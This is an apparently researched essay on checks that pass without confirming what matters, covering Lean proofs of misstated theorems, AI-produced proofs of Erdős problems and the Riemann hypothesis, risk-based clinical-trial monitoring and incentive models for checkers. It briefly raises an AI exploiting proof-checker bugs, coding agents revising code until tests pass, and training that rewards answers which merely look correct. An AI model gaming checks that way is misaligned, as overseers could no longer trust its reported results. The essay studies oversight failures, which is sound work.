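A Lean file contains definitions (of a prime number, for example), a statement about the things defined, and a proof of that statement. Lean's *kernel*, a small core program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, theorems that Lean has already checked, and a few *axioms*, the assumptions on which the mathematics rests. Most definitions come from a shared library called Mathlib. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reports that Mathlib holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

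Hales also describes how quickly AI has changed this work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 working years and is about 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody will read a proof that long, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the kernel.

That trust is mostly justified. AI models did find several bugs in Lean's kernel and similar checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent attempt this unless asked to. Mathematicians now guard against such bugs by running several independently written checkers on the same proof.

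In the patch example's terms, *m* is close to zero for faulty proofs, since almost none pass. But it is 100% for correct proofs of the wrong statement, because the kernel has no information about what the mathematician meant.

### True for the wrong reason

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a Google DeepMind collection of research problems stated in Lean, describes a faulty definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 7. The definition required the coefficient of *x*ⁱ to be odd for every whole number *i*. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above its highest power are zero. The coefficient of *x*³ in the example is therefore 0, which is even, so the example does not meet the definition.

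No polynomial meets that definition, so any statement that begins "every polynomial with only odd coefficients" is true, even if it ends "is equal to 12". Lean would correctly accept a short proof of such a statement. The corrected definition considers only coefficients up to the highest power.

A mistake that makes a statement too weak only makes the proof easier to find, but one that makes it false is easier to catch because it blocks the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it can pass.

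*Formal Conjectures* uses the word *misformalisation* for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. Contributors to the collection have corrected 291 of them. In almost half, the person translating had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from overlooking how Lean treats numbers and operations. The researchers audited 100 statements and found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

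### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős left well over a thousand mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 in Lean within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first needed to confirm the statement was correct.

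Bloom replied that the proof was correct and did answer a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, from two obscure 1997 problem collections, and its proof did not appear to help with the harder one in the original 1996 paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved the problem.

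The Lean statement contained an unintended extra condition, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The weakness that mattered was in Erdős's wording, so a perfect translation would have preserved it. Someone could have found the extra condition by carefully comparing the Lean code with the website, but they had to go back to the 1996 paper to discover the harder problem.

In other cases the translation itself is wrong. A month earlier, mathematicians working on problem 707 had found that the existing Lean statement was "incorrect for a subtle reason" (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

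In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct proof answers the wrong question. They ran an AI system called Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's problems that the website listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and mathematicians graded the 200 promising answers whose correctness they could settle.

| Result | Answers |
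|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, and for the intended problem | 13 |

A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers and kept the other 63, of which 79% did not solve the intended problem. That share is probably higher than usual, because Aletheia had not received the website's conventions for technical terms and often chose another valid meaning. Errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers made other problems too easy.

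Misstated problems can account for most of an AI system's successes even when they are rare. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open problems, and 3% of them are much easier as written than as intended. If it can prove 80% of those 30 but only 1% of the other 970, it will produce about 34 proofs, and 24 of them will settle the wrong problem. Lean would correctly accept all 34. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* therefore recheck the statement whenever somebody proves an open conjecture.

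### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, written ζ, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The statement it proves takes up two lines of Mathlib, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. In words, it is:

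For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page about the statement, removes its conditions one at a time to see what goes wrong. Without the first exception the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The second exception is for 1, where ζ is undefined. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ a value of about −0.977 there. An early version lacked this exception, and two mathematicians pointed out the problem. The exception makes no difference because the assigned value is not zero. If it had been zero, the formal statement without the exception would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

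Experts had settled these details well before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published an account of the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so Alpöge and Claude had to prove a statement that other people had written and examined, much as researchers doing a registered report must follow a plan that reviewers have already approved.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification is based on four questions.

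| Question | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted Mathlib's definition |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people, who compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two programs, which compared its theorem with a separate file containing only the statement |
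| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |

Only the first question calls for mathematical judgement. The third matters because code can change the meaning of a familiar name, so a theorem can look right when it isn't. On the fourth, two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked all five of the release's main theorems, including a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Rubinstein shows each theorem as it is written in Lean and explains why the Lean statement matches the mathematical one. He also reports searching every file for unproved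 assumptions, compiling the full release, replaying every file through Lean's kernel and checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out assuming the conclusion.

Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company that produced the proof. This is less worrying than an AI reviewer approving its own developer's work, because the verdicts came from fixed programs and anyone can repeat the checks with the scripts Rubinstein published. Several other people independently reached the same result.

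On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. The shorter proof hardly changed what a person had to read. Artificial Wasteland counts 19 lines of statements, or 24 with the list of axioms, and the file that holds most of them is identical in both releases. Those lines rely on Mathlib's definition of ζ and much else, so a reader who distrusts Mathlib has more to examine. The two releases also use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland has not formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent.

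Checking the theorem did not require understanding the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the argument, but the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

### When the statement is long

Few modern theorems can be stated in two lines of Mathlib. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

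According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that the code proves it. This is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believe, since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the statement false and block the proof. A successful proof offers less protection against a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture about algebra that has been open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is a corollary from partway through the paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who concludes that the conjecture is proved because Lean accepted the file makes the same substitution as a judge who takes a verified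 quotation for a verified answer.

### Reading the question

In *Asking the Right Question*, an essay from Stanford, Miranda (2026) presents this division of labour as a form of scalable oversight. People cannot keep up with the text that AI models produce, so Miranda's rule is that they check the short statement of the question themselves and leave the long argument to a program.

The essay also explains how this can fail. One of Miranda's colleagues had described researchers who skim AI output, trust it and move on, and another had seen students who were confident of a finding they could not explain. Formal proof does not prevent either habit, and Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all. The statement is the only part left for a person to check, so the reader has to understand it, including the definitions and assumptions, rather than skim it.

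Reading the statement may be harder than it sounds. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment often misjudged incorrect statements about a piece of code. AI systems also increasingly write the formal statements. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had AI translate 18 of the 68 Erdős problems in a new benchmark, and warned that errors might remain because its staff are not Lean experts.

Readers can test a formal statement as well as read it. They can use Lean to prove simple facts that should follow from a definition, as contributors to *Formal Conjectures* do with more than 2,000 test statements. Anyone who had tried to prove that 3*x*² + 5*x* + 7 has only odd coefficients would have discovered the faulty definition at once. Readers can also remove a condition and see which counterexamples appear, or have an AI system try to prove and disprove the statement before anyone relies on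 it. Google DeepMind regularly uses AI this way, and the results mostly reveal misformalisations.

### Why software and the physical world leave more to check

Mathematicians have agreed for generations on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but most software has no agreed statement of what it should do. Its requirements are spread across documents, conversations and the expectations of users, who may disagree or change their minds. If a programmer specifies that a bill must equal the sum of all approved charges, Lean can verify that the code meets this specification even if the code ignores refunds.

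A complete specification may also be nearly as complicated as the program. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site written entirely in Lean. The author proved only a few of its properties and defined a version as correct if it passes two existing test suites, although tests cover only part of what users want.

Miranda is more optimistic and suggests that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. But someone would still have to judge whether the formula matched what people meant by love, with no Mathlib definition to compare it with.

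Claims about the physical world also depend on assumptions that no proof can establish. Researchers could use Lean to prove that an insulin pump's software always calculates the dose given by its formula. But whether that dose is safe depends on the sensor's accuracy and on how patients respond to insulin, and they can only learn these by measuring them.

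## Clinical-trial monitors who moved from checking every entry to checking the main risks

Researchers run clinical trials to measure how patients respond to a medicine, usually by assigning people at random to the new treatment or to an alternative, such as a placebo. The company or institution responsible for a trial, called the *sponsor*, relies on hospitals and clinics (*sites*) to treat the patients and record what happens. The sponsor needs to know that the result is right and that the trial is not putting patients at undue risk. Nobody can watch every appointment, so sponsors send monitors to the sites.

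Monitors have traditionally spent much of each visit on *source data verification*. Site staff copy results from patients' medical records into the trial's forms, and the monitor compares the two. If staff entered a blood pressure of 142 as 124, they correct the form. Many sponsors had monitors check every entry for every patient.

### What a matching entry confirms

A match between the trial form and the patient's medical record confirms that somebody copied the entry accurately, but the record itself may be wrong. A doctor who invents a patient can put the same invented results in both documents. A doctor who knows which patients received the drug may judge their recovery too generously, and the monitor will find the same judgement in the record and on the form.

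Random copying errors usually do less damage than a bias of this kind. Suppose a trial gives 1,000 patients a drug that does nothing and 1,000 a placebo, and half of each group recovers.

| What goes wrong | Recorded recoveries, drug | Recorded recoveries, placebo | Does verification reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | |
| Staff miscopy 2% of outcomes in each group | About 500 | About 500 | Yes |
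| Doctors record a tenth of the unrecovered drug patients as recovered | 550 | 500 | No |

The difference in the last row is statistically significant by the usual test, so a useless drug would appear to work. If the drug did work and 600 patients recovered, the copying errors would only reduce its apparent benefit from 10 percentage points to 9.6.

A monitor may also overlook a patient who should not be in the trial. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared one trial's results with and without full verification. Most of the discrepancies were random copying errors, and correcting them did not change the main conclusions. Yet *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) reports that four ineligible patients remained in the trial after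 monitors had checked every entry.

Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, write that people often concluded after a full check that the data were correct because they all matched the source. They call this reasoning flawed, and it clearly substitutes agreement with the source for correctness. *Appendix 4* to their review cites a survey of Canadian critical-care researchers in which 98.5% of respondents called verification an important part of quality assurance.

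### What full verification cost and changed

Sheetz and colleagues analysed 1,168 completed studies in which monitors had verified at least 30% of the entries. In the median study, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data. All methods together, including automatic checks by the software, corrected 3.7%.

The 1.1% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers also credited verification with corrections that sites made soon after a monitor's check, unless another query explained them. But they could not tell important entries from trivial ones, so a few of the corrections may have mattered a great deal. Most of the researchers worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring, and the others worked for Medidata, which supplied the data.

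Hamidi and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes up 46% of monitors' time at sites and accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost. *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013) found that checking a few forms in a British prostate cancer trial took an average of 51 minutes per participant. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 participants would need about 850 hours.

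Despite this expense, nobody seems to know how many errors monitors miss. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles on the quality of verification and found no absolute measure of its accuracy. The studies compared one way of checking with another, so an error that both missed would go uncounted.

### From the 2013 guidance to ICH E6(R3)

US regulations never specified how sponsors should monitor their trials, but many companies believed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, preferred frequent visits and checks of every entry. In major trials, companies typically visited each site every four to eight weeks. The FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013) tried to correct this impression by noting that regulators had relied on important trials with no regular site visits. It recommended that sponsors concentrate on the errors most likely to harm patients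 or distort the result.

The approach is called *risk-based monitoring*. In a trial of a drug to prevent strokes, it might work as follows:

1. The sponsor lists the data and processes that are critical to patients' safety or the trial's result. These include consent, eligibility, who received which treatment, serious side effects and whether each patient had a stroke. Routine body temperatures probably do not make the list.
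2. For each item, the sponsor considers how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how easily someone would detect it. For example, doctors might guess from a side effect which patients are taking the drug, and then judge borderline strokes differently.
3. The sponsor matches the safeguards to the risks. A committee that doesn't know who received the drug could judge every suspected stroke, while monitors verify only a sample of the less important entries. Sometimes the sponsor can remove a risk altogether by changing the trial's design.
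4. Statisticians compare the sites from a central office. They look for missing data, high dropout rates, and results that vary too little, which can be a sign of invention. Monitors then visit the sites that stand out.

Unusual results at a site are a reason to look more closely, not proof of a problem. If 5% of patients have a stroke, a site with 80 patients has a 1.7% chance of having none. Among 200 sites of that size, about three would report no strokes by chance.

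The international rules changed more slowly. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) issues a guideline, E6, so that regulators in different countries can accept the same trial data. The 1996 version allowed sponsors to rely entirely on central monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, and a 2016 addendum encouraged risk-based methods. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) allows sponsors to use central monitoring on its own, and allows monitors to check a sample of the data against patients' records. The FDA issued its final version in September 2025, as Galio (2026) notes in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*.

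In 2013 the FDA acknowledged that it had little evidence that any method of monitoring, including site visits, worked better than another. Several research groups have since compared methods in real trials.

### ADAMON and the meaning of non-inferiority

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of ADAMON, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to one of two strategies. Under extensive monitoring, monitors verified all the data for every patient. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but otherwise concentrated on key data for a sample of patients. In low-risk trials, however, they visited each site once and checked only the patients recruited by then. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours at the sites.

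Auditors who did not know which strategy a site had received then checked the files of 1,618 patients for major violations in consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of the trial's outcome and reporting of serious side effects. They found at least one violation in 64.2% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at the sites with risk-adapted monitoring. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, the odds of a violation were 0.96 times as high with risk-adapted monitoring (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.39).

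ADAMON was a *non-inferiority* study, which tests whether a new method is worse than the usual one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at an odds ratio of 1.82, equivalent to a rise in violations from 7% of patients to 12%. The whole confidence interval fell below that margin, which ruled out a difference that large but not a smaller one. For example, if half of patients had violations under extensive monitoring, the interval would allow for about 8 percentage points more under the cheaper strategy.

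Non-inferiority also does not mean that either strategy worked well. The researchers had expected violations in 5% to 10% of patients and found them in 62%. They saw no sign that either kind of monitoring prevented new violations, though monitors did get some existing ones corrected. Many violations came from complicated or ambiguous rules in the trials' plans, which checking at the sites would not have simplified. ADAMON also excluded high-risk trials, where the two strategies would have differed little.

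One result favours extensive monitoring. Auditors found 23 serious side effects that extensively monitored sites had never reported, compared with 50 at the other sites (3.0 and 5.8 per 100 audited patients, without adjusting for differences between the trials). The share of patients with any violation in side-effect reporting was almost the same (18.4% and 18.1%). This suggests that the extra visits mostly turned missing reports into late ones, which may be much better for patients' safety than no report at all.

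### START and TEMPER

START, an international trial of HIV treatment, tested whether annual site visits added anything to other checks. It randomly assigned 99 sites to receive visits and 97 to receive none (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020, *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*). All the sites had central monitoring and twice-yearly checks by their own staff.

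The researchers recorded major violations in 6.4% of participants at visited sites and 3.8% at the others. Since the sites were assigned at random, the visits probably uncovered problems that otherwise went unnoticed rather than causing more of them. Visits were especially good at finding ineligible participants, although the estimate is very imprecise (an odds ratio of 12.2, with an interval from 1.8 to 85.2). ADAMON avoided this difference in detection by sending auditors to both of its groups.

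The visits cost over $2 million. They revealed violations in about 55 more participants than the rate at unvisited sites would predict, or one additional participant for every $37,000 spent. Consent problems were the most common violation. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits had limited value for the trial.

TEMPER, a non-randomised study, tested whether central monitoring can pick out the sites that most need a visit. In three cancer trials, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018, *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*) paired sites that had set off warning signs, such as late answers to data queries, with similar sites that had set off few or none. Monitors visited both sites in each pair. The table gives the share of the 42 sites in each group where monitors found at least one new major or critical problem.

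| Problems counted | Sites with warning signs | Matched sites | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 points (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| All except renewed consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 points (8.0 to 44.4) |
| All except any consent problem | 69.0% | 45.2% | 23.8 points (3.3 to 44.4) |

The warning signs did not clearly separate the two groups on the main measure (first row). They separated the groups better when the researchers excluded failures to renew patients' consent, which usually followed an update about a drug's side effects. A committee had recommended this analysis before seeing any results. Even with those failures excluded, monitors found serious problems at well over half the sites that central monitoring would have passed over.

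Wagland, on the blog of an Oxford trials unit, took the high rate of problems as support for site visits, whereas Stenning and colleagues stressed that none of the problems cast doubt on the trials' results.

### The Cochrane review

Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021) reviewed eight studies. Its best evidence came from two large studies that compared risk-based with extensive monitoring. The risk of a major or critical finding was 1.03 times as high with risk-based monitoring (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). The reviewers were moderately certain that risk-based monitoring was not inferior. Their certainty about most other comparisons was low or very low.

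In one study of verification, the database after targeted checks differed from the fully verified one by about 1.5%. Targeted checking also gave data managers more work.

All of this research measured broken rules, because there was no practical way to count wrong conclusions about treatments. This limitation resembles the monitors' own problem. In ADAMON, 180 of the 292 consent violations concerned the date beside a signature, and auditors found no evidence that anyone had unknowingly entered a trial. A monitoring strategy could leave more wrong dates than the usual approach and still protect patients and results equally well. It could also match the usual approach on total violations but miss the few that mattered.

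### Paper risk assessments, rare fraud and old habits

A risk assessment can become a form to fill in. An inspector can easily see that a sponsor has rated every risk, but has trouble telling whether anyone thought about the ratings or copied them from the last trial. The ratings may also be a poor guide to where problems will occur. Von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017), in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, examined 43 studies monitored under the ADAMON system and did not find more problems in the high-risk studies than in the others. They suspect that researchers prepare risky studies better because regulation is tighter. High-risk studies may still deserve more attention, because an error in one can do more harm.

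To keep these assessments from becoming a formality, ICH asks sponsors to set acceptable limits before the trial where relevant, such as on how many patients drop out, and to investigate if the trial exceeds them. Sponsors should also review their safeguards during the trial and disclose important problems in its final report. A careless sponsor could set limits too loose to be useful, but an outsider can at least compare them with what happened.

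Fraud is a harder problem because it is rare and the people responsible try to hide it. Suppose a site reports 20 patients but invented one of them, with no matching medical record. A monitor who checks four patients at random has a 20% chance of choosing the invented one, while a monitor who checks all 20 will certainly reach it. If the site invented three, the chance of choosing at least one rises to 51%. Under ADAMON's risk-adapted strategy, monitors closed this gap with little work by confirming that every patient existed, even where they verified little else.

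If the site has also forged the records, full verification may do no better than a sample. The FDA cites several publications suggesting that central statistical checks can detect invented data more readily than site visits can. But statisticians need enough patients to recognise a suspicious pattern, so a small fraud at a small site could escape both methods. The trials of monitoring provide little evidence about detecting fraud. START's researchers found none among 4,371 participants, so they could not compare how well the two approaches detect it.

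Some sponsors still check every entry. Hamidi and colleagues report that only 20% of the industry had adopted reduced verification before the COVID-19 pandemic. Academic units moved sooner, partly because they had less money for visits. *Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey in which 36 of 37 British units used central monitoring to guide or supplement site visits.

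Hamidi and colleagues reasonably argue that a sponsor should not cut verification without knowing how many critical errors it would then miss, but sponsors who check everything don't know how many errors their monitors miss either. An appendix to Hamidi and colleagues' review notes that Sheetz and colleagues, despite their low opinion of verification, allowed that visits may help to find unreported side effects at some sites. ADAMON's count of unreported side effects also supports this. A sponsor who cuts back on checking that data were copied correctly could therefore have monitors spend some of the time saved reading patients' records for events missing from the trial's forms.

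## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, people can finish a check without learning whether the work is right. This is true even of jobs as different as those of trial monitors who match forms to medical records and raters who skim AI answers. The first table compares the claim that matters with what is easy to check, and gives the best available figures for how often bad work passes.

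| Case | Consequential claim | Checkable attribute | How often bad work passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | The estimate is reasonable | The sums are right and the inputs match the documents | Unknown overall; a bad growth rate always passes recalculation |
| Code review | The change behaves as intended | The code is readable | Unknown for people; AI reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of wrong patches |
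| Coding agents | The code does what the programmer asked | The tests pass | 43 of 71 planted silent defects (61%) |
| Peer review | The evidence supports the conclusion | The manuscript looks complete | 41% of reviewers did not recommend rejecting a trial report with ten major errors |
| Preference labels | The answer is correct and meets the request | It is long, confident and full of citations | In one disputed experiment, 41% to 47% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% to 70% after |
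| Debate | The answer is right | The quotations are genuine | Human judges were wrong after 12% to 42% of debates, depending on the experiment |
| Machine-checked mathematics | The theorem that the mathematician had in mind is true | Lean accepts the proof | Almost never for a faulty proof; always for a correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Trial monitoring | The result is right and the patients are safe | The form matches the medical record | Unknown overall; a false record with a matching form always passes |

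These rates cannot be used to rank the professions, because they depend on which errors the researchers planted and how hard those errors were to find. The second table covers the conditions under which people check.

| Case | Who judges the checker | Can the producer exploit the attribute? | When the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Senior colleagues and inspectors, from the audit file | Yes, by supplying plenty of figures to trace | Sometimes when the company sells the asset |
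| Code review | Usually nobody, unless a bug appears | In principle, by tidying faulty code | When a user meets the bug |
| Coding agents | Often only the programmer who did the checking | Yes, by revising the code until the tests pass | When somebody enters an input that the tests left out |
| Peer review | The editor, from the written report | Yes, by inventing data or hiding failed analyses | Often years later, if ever |
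| Preference labels | The developer, mostly from the labels | Yes, and training rewards it | Rarely, if the request has no answer key |
| Debate | Researchers who know the answer; in real use, perhaps nobody | Yes, by quoting out of context | At once in experiments; in real use, perhaps never |
| Machine-checked mathematics | Anyone who reruns the programs | Hardly, except through the statement | When an expert compares the statement with its source |
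| Trial monitoring | The sponsor and regulators' inspectors | Yes, by inventing both the record and the form | Sometimes years later, from odd patterns in the data |

In most of the cases, checkers seldom hear about the bad work they approved, and when they do it can be long afterwards, so they have little chance to learn from it. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* describes how the anaesthetist John Carlisle examined one researcher's trials in 2012. If a trial assigns patients at random, differences between the groups at the start arise by chance. Carlisle showed that the differences in these trials were very unlikely to be due to chance, and the investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers.

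### Where the checking breaks down

Checking can fail at four stages. The checker may never ask the right question, run a check that could not reveal the error, misread evidence that does reveal it, or see the error and approve the work anyway. Only the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues followed people through all four stages. In roughly four out of five failures in that experiment, the participant never obtained evidence of the bug.

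The clearest sign that checkers fail to ask the right question comes from code review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them experienced developers, review a code change with two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe encryption method. Reviewers asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the flaws as those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the two flaws, made no significant difference. Many reviewers who missed the flaws evidently had the skill to find them but were not looking for them.

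Auditors also fail at this stage when they confirm an estimate piece by piece without asking whether the whole estimate is believable. A mathematician fails at the same stage by accepting a formal proof without comparing the statement it proves with the original problem.

Madoff's examiners knew to ask for independent trading data but never sent the request. Clinical trial monitors who look for false data by matching forms to records are using a check that cannot reveal it. In debates, the judge depends on others for evidence. Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment went wrong more often because a debater chose quotations poorly than because they misread the quotations they had.

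The best-documented cases of reviewers approving work despite a known error involve AI code reviewers. They often described a defect in a patch and then approved the patch, although some of those patches may have been acceptable.

Peer review and preference labelling are harder to classify. A peer reviewer whose report omits a planted error may not have looked for it, may have misunderstood it, or may have noticed it and not bothered to write it down. A preference label records only the rater's choice. Hosking and colleagues asked raters directly about factual errors, and the raters still missed many, so not being asked cannot be the only reason raters miss errors. But the researchers could not see whether those raters had looked anything up.

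### Why effort flows to work that others can review

Economists have a simple explanation for some of these failures: a bonus can make people work harder, but it also changes how they divide their attention among tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics worry that teachers will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

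The same model applies to a checker whose supervisor counts documented findings. Let *a* be the hours the checker spends on checks that produce such findings, and *b* the hours spent judging the consequential claim, which may leave nothing to count. The checker earns

pay = *w* + *r* × *a*,

where *w* is a fixed salary and *r* is the reward for an hour of documented checking. (The full model also allows for luck in the measured results.) The effort costs the checker an amount that depends only on the total, *a* + *b*. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, say eight hours a day.

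Without a bonus (*r* = 0), the checker has no reason to favour either task and is willing to split the eight hours as the employer asks. If there is any bonus, moving an hour from *b* to *a* adds *r* to the checker's pay for no extra effort, so the checker moves hours until *b* is zero. If neglecting the unmeasured task makes the whole job worthless, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary, even if the checker does not mind uncertain pay.

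Real checkers usually care about getting the answer right, which softens the result. Suppose that doing both tasks properly gives the checker satisfaction worth 30 ln *a* + 30 ln *b* dollars a day. The logarithms (ln) mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. In an eight-hour day, the best split for the checker is the one where another hour would be worth the same on either task:

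*r* + 30/*a* = 30/*b*.

| Reward per documented hour | Hours on documented checks (*a*) | Hours on the consequential claim (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| $5 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| $10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| $20 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

A $10 bonus increases documented checking by 50% but halves the time spent on the claim that matters. A manager who sees only the findings would think the bonus had worked.

The effect can reverse if doing one task makes the other easier. An auditor who traces a rent forecast to the leases may discover that half of them expire next year, which is a reason to doubt the forecast. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task is more worthwhile in such cases.

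Experiments with auditors support the basic prediction. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* (2024), 182 experienced auditors planned more hours for an account when inspectors were likely to examine it. They took hours from accounts that inspectors were less likely to examine, even if those accounts had a high risk of misstatement. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, they added about seven hours for trade receivables (money that customers owe), although the risk of error in that account had not changed.

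The auditors in Mocadlo's experiment, who did the work rather than planning it, also tended to start with the objective task, and their work on the subjective task suffered under time pressure. But starting with the objective task may have been a sensible way to finish on time, since 42% of the auditors who did so completed both tasks, compared with 26% of those who started with the subjective one. Their choice also depended heavily on which task they had read about first.

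Other evidence fits less well. The audit managers studied by Maksymov and colleagues budgeted more hours for the steps that were harder to review, even under time pressure. Planning an audit may differ from carrying one out because the manager who sets the budget does not have to do the work. Inspections can also harm judgement without drawing effort away. In *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, Bhaskar found that inspections increased effort only for higher-risk clients and led to worse decisions about lower-risk ones, apparently because they made auditors anxious.

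### Unnoticed, rewarded or unavoidable

People may check the wrong thing because they do not notice they are doing it, because someone rewards them for it, or because they cannot check the claim that matters. Each cause calls for a different remedy. A reminder may be enough for a reviewer who has not thought about security, but it will not help one who lacks the necessary data. Access to the data may do little for a checker whose employer rewards checking something else.

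Evidence from code review, coding agents and auditing supports failure to notice as an explanation. Programmers who missed silent defects were usually confident that their code met the requirements. Further analysis of the mindset experiment by Griffith and colleagues suggested that the prompted auditors did better because they thought differently, not because they worked harder.

The security experiment is hard to interpret because, as Braz and colleagues note, some developers do not regard security as their responsibility. The instruction to focus on security may have reminded reviewers of a question they had forgotten, or it may have told them what the researchers would count. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on security in code review, cites a finding that only 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project concerned security, and the same doubt applies to that finding.

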